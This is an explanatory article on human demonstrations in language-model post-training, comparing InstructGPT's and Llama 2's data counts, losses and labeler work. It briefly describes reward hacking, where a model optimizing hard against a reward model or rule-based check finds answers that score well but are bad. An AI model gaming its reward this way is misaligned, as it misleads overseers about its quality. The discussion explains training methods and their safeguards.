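# How many human-written demonstrations production language models are trained on, and what one more is worth

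## Where people's writing enters the training of an assistant

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

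People supply material for post-training in several ways. The most direct is the human demonstration, a prompt paired with an answer that a person wrote for a model to imitate. Developers have published demonstration counts for only some of their models. Those counts run to thousands or tens of thousands, whereas pretraining datasets contain hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

### What a pretrained model does with an instruction

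In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 that it had post-trained to follow instructions. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) explains that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text rather than to perform the task a user wants. In one example, both models received the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT produced a sentence about people who went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back.

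GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model continues a prompt as if it were text on a random web page, and a page with one exercise for children often has more.

Size alone does not remove the problem. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later and larger pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The pretrained model evidently had the fact but did not present it as an answer and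 then stop.

OpenAI suggested from cases like these that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since its procedure used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations could have a large effect. Lambert holds a similar view in the RLHF Book but resists treating post-training as a matter of style that a few thousand examples can teach. He points out that training a pretrained model by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests.

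### Imitating a written answer

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. Suppose a labeler, someone the developer pays to produce training data, answers the moon-landing prompt with three sentences that a six-year-old could follow. The developer joins the prompt and answer into one sequence, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The developer then runs the model over the sequence and measures the probability it gave each token of the labeler's answer.

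The standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the following, in slightly simplified notation from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\!\left(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i}
$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ prompts, $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its answer, $T_i$ is that answer's length in tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability assigned by the model with parameters $\theta$. If the model gives the labeler's next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum in the numerator; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where the labeler wrote tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

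The prompt appears in the formula only as context. Developers mask its tokens, giving them no weight in the loss, so the model is trained to write answers, not prompts. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), the paper behind the first Tülu models, gives every token in the assistant's turns a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of 0. Apart from the masking, the loss is the same as in pretraining, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* notes.

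Masking the prompt is conventional but may not be the best choice. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and answer tokens, and the conventional setting did not give the best average score for any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by about 6.5 percent on average, though they picked the winners by the same benchmark scores that they report, which probably overstates the gain. More relevant here, training on the prompts alone made a pretrained model better at following instructions in many cases, though not all. Some of the benefit of a demonstration may therefore come from its prompt.

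The formula also sums over tokens, not demonstrations, so a 600-token answer weighs as much as ten 60-token answers. The calculation is the same whether a labeler wrote $y_i$, a labeler corrected it, or another model produced it, so a reader cannot tell from the size of an "SFT dataset" how many answers people wrote.

### Judging answers that a model wrote

Training a model by imitation requires somebody to write good answers. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert asks whether it is easier to write a good demonstration or to tell a good example from a bad one. For many tasks the second looks easier, since plenty of people can pick the better of two poems without being able to write either. A more basic reason to collect judgments is that nobody can write down a loss function for "a good explanation for a child", so developers use preferences as a proxy signal, as Lambert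 puts it in *Preference Data*.

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two or more model answers to the same prompt is better. In the moon landing example, the model has already been through SFT and now writes four answers. Perhaps one digresses into orbital mechanics, one gets the order of events wrong, and two are decent. A labeler ranks them without writing anything. A full ranking of four answers contains six pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

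From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. They usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other, $r_\phi$ for the score and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss for one pair is

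$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\!\left(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)
$$

If two answers have the same score, the labeler is equally likely to prefer either one. If the scores differ by 1, the labeler has a 73 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls this assumption a useful approximation. Labelers' judgments are also noisy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

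In reinforcement learning the developers put the reward model to work. They feed in the moon-landing prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues maximized

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]
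$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model as SFT left it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for people's judgment, and a model that optimizes hard against it will find answers that score well and are bad. No person writes or judges anything during this stage; somebody, a customer in the case of InstructGPT, had only to type the prompt. Yet the demonstrations still have an influence, since the model that learned from them is the reference point in the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues even set the zero of the reward scale at the average score of their labelers' own demonstrations.

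Rejection sampling is a simpler use of the same scores. The developers sample several answers to the moon-landing prompt, keep the one the reward model scores highest, and train on it with the SFT loss given above. That answer takes the place of the labeler's three sentences in the SFT data. A model wrote all of it, though people may have written the prompt and did make the comparisons used to train the reward model.

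### Checking by rule, and copying from a stronger model

For some tasks, a program can check the model's answer and provide the reinforcement-learning signal, which is then called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", kept the earlier objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. In mathematics the check may compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it may run a set of tests, as *DéjàQ* (2026) describes.

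The moon-landing prompt shows a limit of this method, because no program can decide whether an explanation suits a six-year-old. If someone rewrites the prompt to demand exactly two sentences, a program can count them, but it will give full reward to two sentences of nonsense. With this method, people supply the rule and, in mathematics, often the known solution, but they don't need to write a worked answer for the model to imitate.

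The other way to avoid relying on human writers is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. A developer sends the moon-landing prompt to the teacher, stores the answer and uses it for SFT. Training examples whose answers, and sometimes prompts, were written by a model are called synthetic data. They include answers kept after rejection sampling as well as a teacher's outputs. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones for SFT, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now produce better answers at scale than most human writers can. Lambert has worked on such training recipes himself, but this is his judgment rather than an experimental result.

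### Five grades of human involvement

Across these stages a person may do as much as write the whole answer or as little as write a rule.

| What the person does | Who writes the answer | How the work enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the answer | The person | SFT on the person's text |
| Edits a model's answer | A model, then the person | SFT on the edited text, or a comparison that the edited text wins |
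| Chooses between model answers | A model | Comparisons that train a reward model |
| Writes only the prompt | A model | SFT on a sampled or distilled answer, or reinforcement learning |
| Writes only the checking rule | A model | Verifiable reward in reinforcement learning |

Only the first row describes human demonstrations in the strict sense. Editing is a borderline case, since a labeler may rewrite a whole answer or fix a single date. A demonstration of a hundred tokens gives the model a hundred targets to match, while a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. But the choice applies to text the model itself produces, including its mistakes, and it marks one answer as worse, which a demonstration cannot do.

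"Human-annotated" can describe every row of the table, because "annotating" has come to mean whatever a labeler does. Axios, for example, reported that people had annotated and rated InstructGPT's responses, which is true but leaves out the answers that labelers wrote from scratch. A dataset of human-annotated prompts may contain no human-written answers. A single training example can also combine several kinds of human work, as when a labeler writes a prompt, chooses the better of two model answers and then corrects it.

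The label "synthetic," by contrast, understates how much people contribute. In the usual method, as Lambert describes it, developers start with good prompts, often human-written, ask a strong model for variations on them, and have the same or another strong model write the answers. This easily yields ten times as much data. If developers post-trained the answering model on human demonstrations and comparisons, some of that human work influences every answer it writes, but a count of the human-written data used to train the new model won't include it. Lambert adds that developers still need human data for tasks unlike those that models already handle well, such as professional work in health care and law.

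A published count of human-written answers covers only one of the table's five rows. The published counts are small compared with pretraining data, and human-written answers have become a smaller share of post-training data too. According to the RLHF Book, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks, and about a million prompts is enough for an excellent starting point for later training stages.

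## What counts as one demonstration: InstructGPT's 13,000

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on about 13,000 demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and an answer that a labeler wrote. Ouyang and colleagues give the exact number, 12,725, in an appendix. They kept another 1,653 out of training as a validation set, which they used to choose between versions of the model. Labelers also wrote 11,295 of the training prompts, and the other 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers.

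### Why labelers wrote the first prompts

Customers sent text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API and received a continuation. Since the model only continued text, they tended to write prompts that set up a continuation. One illustrative prompt in the InstructGPT paper has a heading for boys' names, two names and the number 3, and the model completes the list. Customers seldom sent the regular GPT-3 models plain instructions, so OpenAI had few for its labelers to answer and asked them to write some.

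The labelers wrote three kinds of prompts. Some were for any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. Others contained an instruction and several worked examples. The labelers based the rest on uses that people had described when applying for API access. A separate labeler first turned those applications into vague task descriptions to remove anything specific to an applicant.

OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, which it deployed in January 2021, on a subset of these demonstrations using SFT alone. Customers then began to send it instructions. Ouyang and colleagues took their later prompts from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, where users saw a notice that the company might train on what they typed. The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 from any one user and filtered out personal information.

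This history explains why customers wrote 11 percent of the prompts in the SFT training set, but 80 percent of those used to train the reward model and all of those used in reinforcement learning. The main tests also used customers' prompts, so most of the demonstrations answered prompts from a different source than the test prompts.

### How one instruction became several examples

A few-shot prompt contains solved cases of a task, followed by the case the model has to solve. In the paper's example, the instruction is to give the sentiment of a tweet, and the labeler supplies several tweets, each with the answer "Positive" or "Negative."

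Suppose the labeler supplies five tweets with their answers. OpenAI can put the instruction, four tweets with their answers and the fifth tweet into the prompt, and train the model to produce the fifth answer. It can do the same for each of the other four tweets, which makes five training examples. In general, $K$ query-answer pairs give $K$ training examples, each with the other $K-1$ pairs in its prompt. The five examples here share the same instruction and the same five tweets, and differ only in how the tweets are arranged and which one-word answer is the target.

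The paper's appendix also gives a slightly different account, in which the researchers built several examples from one instruction by sampling different sets of the labeler's solved cases. In the first procedure, each written answer is the target exactly once, so there are more examples than instructions but exactly as many examples as answers. In the second, the same answer could be the target several times, so there could be more examples than answers too.

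Ouyang and colleagues don't publish $K$, the number of pairs per instruction, or the share of prompts that were few-shot, so the number of distinct instructions is unknown. If all 11,295 labeler-written training prompts came from instructions with five pairs each, there would be 2,259 instructions. There would be more if many of the prompts were single tasks, and fewer if the typical instruction had ten pairs.

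The same team had trouble with overlapping examples when it trained the reward model. A labeler who ranks between four and nine answers to a prompt produces between 6 and 36 pairs, and pairs from one ranking share answers. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs too closely and predicted new ones worse. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together as a single item. They report no such experiment on the few-shot demonstrations, but a model presumably learns less from five versions of one sentiment task than from five unrelated tasks.

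### The size of the set in tokens

The appendix gives the average length of the answers, for training and validation data together. The 12,845 answers to labelers' prompts averaged 38 tokens, and the 1,533 answers to customers' prompts averaged 88:

$$
12{,}845\times 38 \;+\; 1{,}533\times 88 \;=\; 488{,}110 + 134{,}904 \;\approx\; 623{,}000 \text{ tokens}
$$

At the usual rate of about three English words to four tokens, that is roughly 470,000 words, or four to five long novels. If the averages were the same in the training data alone, its 12,725 answers contained about 555,000 tokens.

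Half of the answers written for labelers' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, and a quarter had nine or fewer, as one would expect if many were labels for few-shot tasks. The prompts were much longer. Labelers' prompts averaged 437 tokens, and the whole set contains about 5.8 million prompt tokens, more than nine times the number of answer tokens.

The paper reproduces five demonstrations. One is a single sentence that uses the word "serendipity," and another turns a recipe into a shopping list of nine ingredients without quantities. A third answers a request for one good and one bad sign in a news article about the job market. The earlier number of weekly jobless claims in the article is 866,000, but the labeler wrote 860,000. Training on that answer makes the model more likely to produce a wrong number as well as the correct format.

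Customers' prompts account for 11 percent of the training examples but about 23 percent of the answer tokens, because the answers to them were longer. If the loss sums over tokens, the 23 percent figure is closer to their actual weight in training.

GPT-3 was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, or some 480,000 for every token in the demonstrations. This estimate is based on the compute used in pretraining, which Ouyang and colleagues put at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, so the total is about $3.1\times10^{23}$ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, and GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters.

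SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 0.13 percent of the pretraining figure. SFT's share of compute is far larger than its share of text, partly because the model also had to process the long prompts and partly because OpenAI trained on each demonstration many times. Training the final version of InstructGPT, which the paper calls PPO-ptx, took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 percent of the pretraining figure.

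### Forty writers and sixteen passes

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling, through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It first gave candidates a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for agreement of about 75 percent or more with their own judgments on the flagging and ranking, and an average grade of about 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

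The test favored careful generalists over specialists. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, nearly nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. The researchers kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with it. They answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the written instructions as the project went on. Labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but OpenAI asked for the reverse in the final evaluations. The demonstrations therefore followed a somewhat different standard from the one labelers later used to judge the models.

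In SFT, the researchers trained for 16 epochs, or complete passes through the demonstrations. With 12,725 examples, that made about 204,000 presentations. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch and then rose, which is normally a sign to stop. The researchers continued because further epochs raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

The later epochs worsened validation loss but improved results by human preference. The two measures can diverge because validation loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the exact words a labeler wrote. A model can assign more probability to its own way of answering, and so less to the labeler's words, while its answers become more useful. Anyone estimating what an extra demonstration is worth therefore has to choose a measure first.

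The 16 epochs apply only to the model that OpenAI evaluated as its SFT baseline. InstructGPT itself had a separate SFT stage before reinforcement learning, with two epochs and 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues also tried one epoch, and the final models did not seem sensitive to the choice. OpenAI trained the versions that customers used on the same human data with a slightly different method.

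### What the demonstrations achieved

Labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They rated GPT-3 lowest. Its answers improved when the researchers put a few well-chosen examples before each prompt, improved again with SFT on the demonstrations, and were best when reinforcement learning followed SFT. Labelers preferred the final 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73 percent of the time, and to plain GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time.

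The step from SFT to reinforcement learning took much more human work. The reward model was trained on rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts, 6,623 written by labelers and 26,584 by customers. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. The final model had the demonstrations, the rankings and over ten times the compute of SFT, so we can't tell from its lead over the SFT model how many extra demonstrations would have had the same effect.

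TruthfulQA, one of the automatic tests, has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the share of true answers rose from 28 percent for GPT-3 to 52 percent for the model trained with SFT alone, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 25 to 27 percent. The SFT model evidently avoided many false answers by saying little. For InstructGPT, the two shares were 71 and 69 percent.

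In a separate test of toxic language, the SFT model was the least toxic of OpenAI's models but also the least preferred, and the researchers suspected that its answers were very short or degenerate. The training data could well have caused this, since half the demonstrated answers to labelers' prompts have 18 tokens or fewer, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

SFT helped with the prompts that customers sent, but it made the model worse at some academic tasks. On SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100, the largest model fell from 64 to 58 when the prompt contained no solved examples. On DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a passage, it fell from 28 to 16.

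### A million examples of another kind

The most direct comparison on quantity seems to be with two much larger datasets, FLAN and T0. Both are collections of public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation, with plain-language instructions added. For each collection, Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples and selected the version that their reward model scored highest. Both selected versions had been trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times as many as in the SFT training set.

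On customers' prompts, labelers preferred the FLAN model's answer to the SFT model's 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model's 27 percent of the time. The researchers call this "slightly worse" in their introduction, which seems too mild. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in front of the prompt. Two of the researchers found those examples in a contest, each spending an hour looking for the best prefix, so training on a million public examples helped OpenAI's customers about as much as two hours of researchers' work on a prefix.

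The datasets differ in much more than their number of examples, so the experiment isn't evidence that quality matters more than quantity, or that 13,000 examples are plenty.

- Public datasets favor tasks with answers that a program can score. Classification and question answering made up about 18 percent of customers' use, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent.
- The researchers also think that public datasets lack the variety of real users' requests, which would limit what a model can learn from them however many examples it gets.
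- OpenAI's own labelers wrote the demonstrations, and OpenAI's labelers judged the results. The SFT model had practiced the kind of answer that they had learned to write and to reward.
- The SFT model made 16 passes through its data, whereas the FLAN and T0 models never met an example twice. Measured in presentations, the difference is roughly four to one, not 70 to one.

A fair test of quantity would change only the number of demonstrations and hold the prompts, writers and training method fixed. Ouyang and colleagues report varying the model size, number of epochs, learning rate, strength of the penalty in reinforcement learning and amount of pretraining text, but not the number of demonstrations. They also do not compare the first InstructGPT, which learned from a subset of the demonstrations, with a model trained on the full set, though that comparison might have been informative.

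The closest thing to a curve of quality against quantity is the reward model's score for the FLAN model, which stopped improving after about 400,000 examples. But the additional examples were more of the same public tasks, so the plateau is weak evidence about the value of a ten-thousandth answer to a customer's request. InstructGPT shows that 13,000 demonstrations were enough to make a model that people clearly preferred to GPT-3. Whether 6,000 would have done nearly as well, or 26,000 much better, is unknown.

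### Instructions, examples, turns, tokens and hours

There are at least five ways to state how much demonstration data InstructGPT used.

| Unit | InstructGPT's SFT training data | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct instruction | Unpublished, but below 12,725 | How many answers labelers wrote for each instruction |
| Training example | 12,725 | Overlap between examples built from one instruction |
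| Dialogue turn | One target answer per example | The length of the answer |
| Answer token | About 555,000 | Whether the text is new, correct or hard to write |
| Labeler hour | Unpublished for demonstrations alone | How much usable text an hour produced |

For the last row, the only figure that exists combines writing and ranking. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, training InstructGPT took about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Spread over 40 people, that is 500 hours each, or about three months of full-time work. If those hours covered all the prompts in the SFT and reward-model datasets and nothing else, the average would be about 18 minutes per prompt. Individual times would vary widely, since labeling a tweet takes seconds and ranking nine long answers may take most of an hour.

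Which of two datasets is larger can depend on whether we count examples or tokens. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully curated prompts and responses. Their set has about a thirteenth as many examples as InstructGPT's. But if the responses averaged 555 tokens, the two sets would contain the same amount of answer text, and if they were longer, LIMA's would contain more. The contrast between 1,000 and 13,000 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that small datasets work well.

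Llama 2's 27,540 annotations are a little over twice InstructGPT's count, but if those answers averaged 200 tokens, the set would hold about ten times as much answer text. Counts also depend on how developers treat conversations. A dialogue with five replies is one item if the developer counts dialogues, as Meta did for some of its Llama 3 data, but five if the developer counts answers. In InstructGPT's data, earlier turns were part of the prompt, and the labeler wrote only the next reply.

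The best unit depends on the purpose. Answer tokens are closest to what the SFT loss adds up, and labeler hours are closest to what the developer pays for. The number of distinct instructions is probably the best guide to how many kinds of task the training data covers, but there is no published count for InstructGPT.

The choice also determines what "one more demonstration" means. OpenAI could have added one to the count by rearranging the same five tweets, with no extra labor, or by having a labeler spend an hour on a long answer to a request unlike any in the set. If an experiment found almost no benefit from adding the rearranged tweets, that would give OpenAI little reason to stop paying for the long answer.

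## When a set is large enough: why Llama 2 stopped at 27,540

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and Llama 2-Chat, the assistants it built from them. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, report that Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat and then stopped. They also explain why, so Llama 2 is a useful case for studying how a developer can tell that it has enough demonstrations, a question InstructGPT left open.

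### From millions of examples to 27,540

Thomas Scialom, who led Llama 2's post-training at Meta, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that the team started with "no idea" whether it needed 100,000, a million or ten million annotations, either for SFT or for preferences. OpenAI had published InstructGPT's counts but not ChatGPT's, and Meta's leaders wanted a rival to ChatGPT as soon as possible.

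Touvron and colleagues began supervised fine-tuning with public instruction data that Meta had already used on the first Llama models. They found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. They set aside millions of third-party examples and paid outside vendors for several thousand new demonstrations. They report that the results "notably improved" but give no scores. The vendors' labelers kept writing demonstrations until the set reached 27,540, and the team concluded that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result.

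The labelers wrote both the prompts and the answers. One published prompt asks for a poem about the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each, and the labeler wrote one that rhymes. Another asks for a brutal roast full of swearing, and the labeler wrote a polite refusal.

Candidates for this work took four tests covering grammar, reading comprehension, writing style, and agreement with Meta's guidelines and its judgments of answer quality. In the last test, they wrote answers to at least six of 18 prompts. Meta told the labelers to put harmlessness above helpfulness, the reverse of what OpenAI had told InstructGPT's labelers. Reviewers then approved each answer the labelers wrote, rejected it with feedback, or fixed small faults themselves.

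Touvron and colleagues don't say how long the demonstrations were, but the first batch of preference data allows a rough guess. The model's answers in that batch averaged 159 tokens. If those early models had learned to write answers about as long as the demonstrations, the 27,540 answers contained some 4.4 million tokens, about eight times as many as InstructGPT's. The set also includes dialogues with several turns, and the count does not show how many.

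It is also unclear whether these demonstrations were the whole SFT set. The model card, Meta's one-page description published with the model, lists public instruction datasets among the fine-tuning data, so some of that data may have been kept. The card also mentions "over one million new human-annotated examples," but nearly all of these were preference comparisons, not demonstrations.

### The move to comparisons

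To check the quality of the demonstrations, Touvron and colleagues compared the labelers' answers in 180 examples with answers from the SFT model. They were surprised to find that the model's answers were "often competitive" with the handwritten ones, and took this as a reason to move labelers from writing answers to comparing them.

In the new task, a labeler wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and rated how much better it was. Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as it hired more labelers and they became faster. The last batch was nine times the size of the demonstration set, and the total was 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 for every demonstration.

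Meta kept training the model to reproduce given answers but stopped paying people to write them. Instead, it used rejection sampling to choose among answers from its latest model. In the early rounds, this was Meta's only form of reinforcement learning. Meta sampled only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the best of those answers, a form of distillation.

The third version trained on selected answers instead of handwritten ones was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines, a skill that the periodic-table demonstration shows. It had learned only from answers that the second version produced. The team fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all the earlier versions, without needing new poems from labelers.

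Touvron and colleagues use four premises to argue for moving the labelers, partly in their account of SFT and partly in a later discussion.

1. After SFT, the model already writes about as well as its labelers.
2. A model that learns by imitation picks up the labelers' inconsistency and their worst answers, and it can't write better than the best of them.
3. People judge answers more reliably than they write them.
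4. The reward model was still becoming more accurate as the team added comparisons.

If all four are true, an extra hour of a labeler's time is better spent on comparisons than on another demonstration. This is plausible, but Meta tested much less of the argument than the argument's influence would suggest.

### Did the model write as well as its labelers?

Touvron and colleagues do not report how many of the 180 comparisons the model won, who judged the answers, or whether the judges knew which ones a person had written. They also don't say whether the prompts came from the training data. If the prompts did, the model had already been trained twice on each labeler's answer, because SFT made two passes through the demonstrations.

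Suppose the result was an even split, with the model's answer better in 90 cases and the labeler's in the other 90. If the 180 prompts were a random sample, the 95 percent margin of error is

$$
1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{180}} \approx 0.073
$$

or about 7 percentage points either way. The model's true win rate could then be anywhere from 43 to 57 percent. At the lower end, labelers would still be clearly better on average. Getting the margin down to 2 points would take about 2,400 pairs. When Meta later compared its finished models with competitors, it used about 4,000 prompts and three raters for each.

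A sample of 180 is still large enough to show a big gap. The team would have noticed if labelers had written the better answer four times out of five. If the judging was fair, the check is decent evidence that the model's answers were not much worse than the labelers'.

But "often competitive" may not mean that each side won half the comparisons. The labelers might have won 60 of the 180 and the model 60, with 60 ties. The model would then have matched or beaten the labelers in two-thirds of cases, but a third of the handwritten answers would have been better than its own. The team could still have improved the model by training it on those answers, or by finding out which kinds of prompts they answered and asking labelers to write more for similar prompts.

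The check also compared the model with the people who wrote its training demonstrations. A model that matches them has learned what it can from their demonstrations, which suggests that more answers of the same kind from the same people would add little. Better writers might have taught it more, since Touvron and colleagues found that demonstrations from different vendors led to "markedly different" performance in the trained models. They don't publish the size of these differences or say which vendor supplied the 180 answers.

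The most useful evidence would have been a curve of model quality against the number of demonstrations, but Touvron and colleagues don't publish one in the main text or in the appendices on fine-tuning and annotation. They plot how successive SFT versions compared with ChatGPT, but don't say how many demonstrations each version was trained on.

### What imitation passes on

Touvron and colleagues argue that even skilled labelers write very differently from one another, and that a model trained on their answers learns this variation, "including, unfortunately, the tail-end of poorly executed annotation." This follows from the SFT loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often labelers actually write each answer. If one demonstration in twenty is careless, and the prompts don't indicate which ones, the model that fits the data best will write a careless answer about one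 time in twenty.

Comparisons can correct this, because labelers reject the careless answers and reinforcement learning then makes them less likely. In Meta's plot of successive versions, the worst answers gradually disappear. However, Meta's reviewers were supposed to remove careless demonstrations before training. If many got past them, stricter review was another possible remedy, but the paper does not compare its cost with that of collecting comparisons.

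The claim that the best labelers set an upper limit needs qualifying. Labelers differ in what they are good at, so a model can learn verse from one and clear explanations from another. It could then be better overall than any single labeler without exceeding the best of them at any one task. It also has knowledge from two trillion tokens of pretraining text. Touvron and colleagues noticed that after SFT on safety demonstrations, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average labeler's. This shows that a model can do better than the typical demonstration it learned from, though it doesn't refute the limit, which concerns the best labelers.

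The limit also depends on whom the developer hires. Meta tested its writers' language skills and agreement with its guidelines, but not their medical, legal or scientific knowledge. A chemist's answers about chemistry would have raised the limit for chemistry. So the argument is a better reason to stop buying answers from the same pool of writers than to stop buying written answers altogether.

### Judging compared with writing

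Touvron and colleagues say people are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one. They also make the familiar point that people can judge answers they could not have written.

Judging seems fairly inconsistent too, based on the team's own figures. In the final evaluations, three people independently judged each pair of answers for helpfulness. The team measured their agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models were compared. Agreement was lowest when the two models were about equally good, as with the largest Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT. Raters agreed much more about safety violations, with an average of 0.92 on Llama 2-Chat's answers.

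To show that judging is more reliable than writing, the team would have needed a similar measure for writing, such as how much quality varied when several labelers answered the same prompts. The paper reports no such measure. Raters who agree can also be wrong, because they may share a bias. The team found that on some factual questions, both models were correct and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style.

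Judging also became harder as the model improved. Labelers more often saw two good answers, and the share of pairs they rated as nearly equal or were unsure about rose sharply.

### Was the next hour better spent on comparisons?

Meta's strongest evidence for its case comes from reward models. The team trained models of several sizes on increasing shares of the comparisons and tested them on held-out ones. Accuracy rose with the amount of data and was still rising at the largest amount tested.

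The final helpfulness reward model picked the answer that labelers preferred in 63 percent of Meta's held-out helpfulness comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Many of the pairs were close, which lowered the score. The model was right 81 percent of the time when labelers had rated one answer significantly better, and 55 percent when they were unsure or saw a negligible difference. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clear cases matters most for improving the assistant.

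The Llama 2 team claims that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better assistant. That is reasonable but not guaranteed, because a model can learn to score well without becoming more useful. The team checked for this with a second reward model trained on public data and saw no sign of it.

Meta needed some of the later comparisons just to keep the reward model accurate. Its accuracy can fall quickly when the assistant starts to write answers unlike those the reward model was trained to judge, so Meta collected new comparisons before each new version of the assistant. Demonstrations don't go out of date in this way, though the assistant may come to write better answers than they do.

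A rising curve for comparisons shows that more comparisons would have helped. To show that they were a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, Meta would also have needed a curve for demonstrations and the cost of each kind of work. Touvron and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as cost-effective but give no cost figures.

Outside estimates fill only part of the gap. In *Llama 2 follow-up*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert first estimated that Meta spent $20 million on preference data, then corrected the figure to about $8 million, or roughly $5.60 per comparison. If a demonstration cost five times as much, all 27,540 would have cost less than $800,000. At that price, Meta could have doubled the demonstration set for about a tenth of what it spent on comparisons, and found out whether the extra answers helped. The team was in a hurry, so it may have had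 good reasons not to, but money was probably not the main obstacle.

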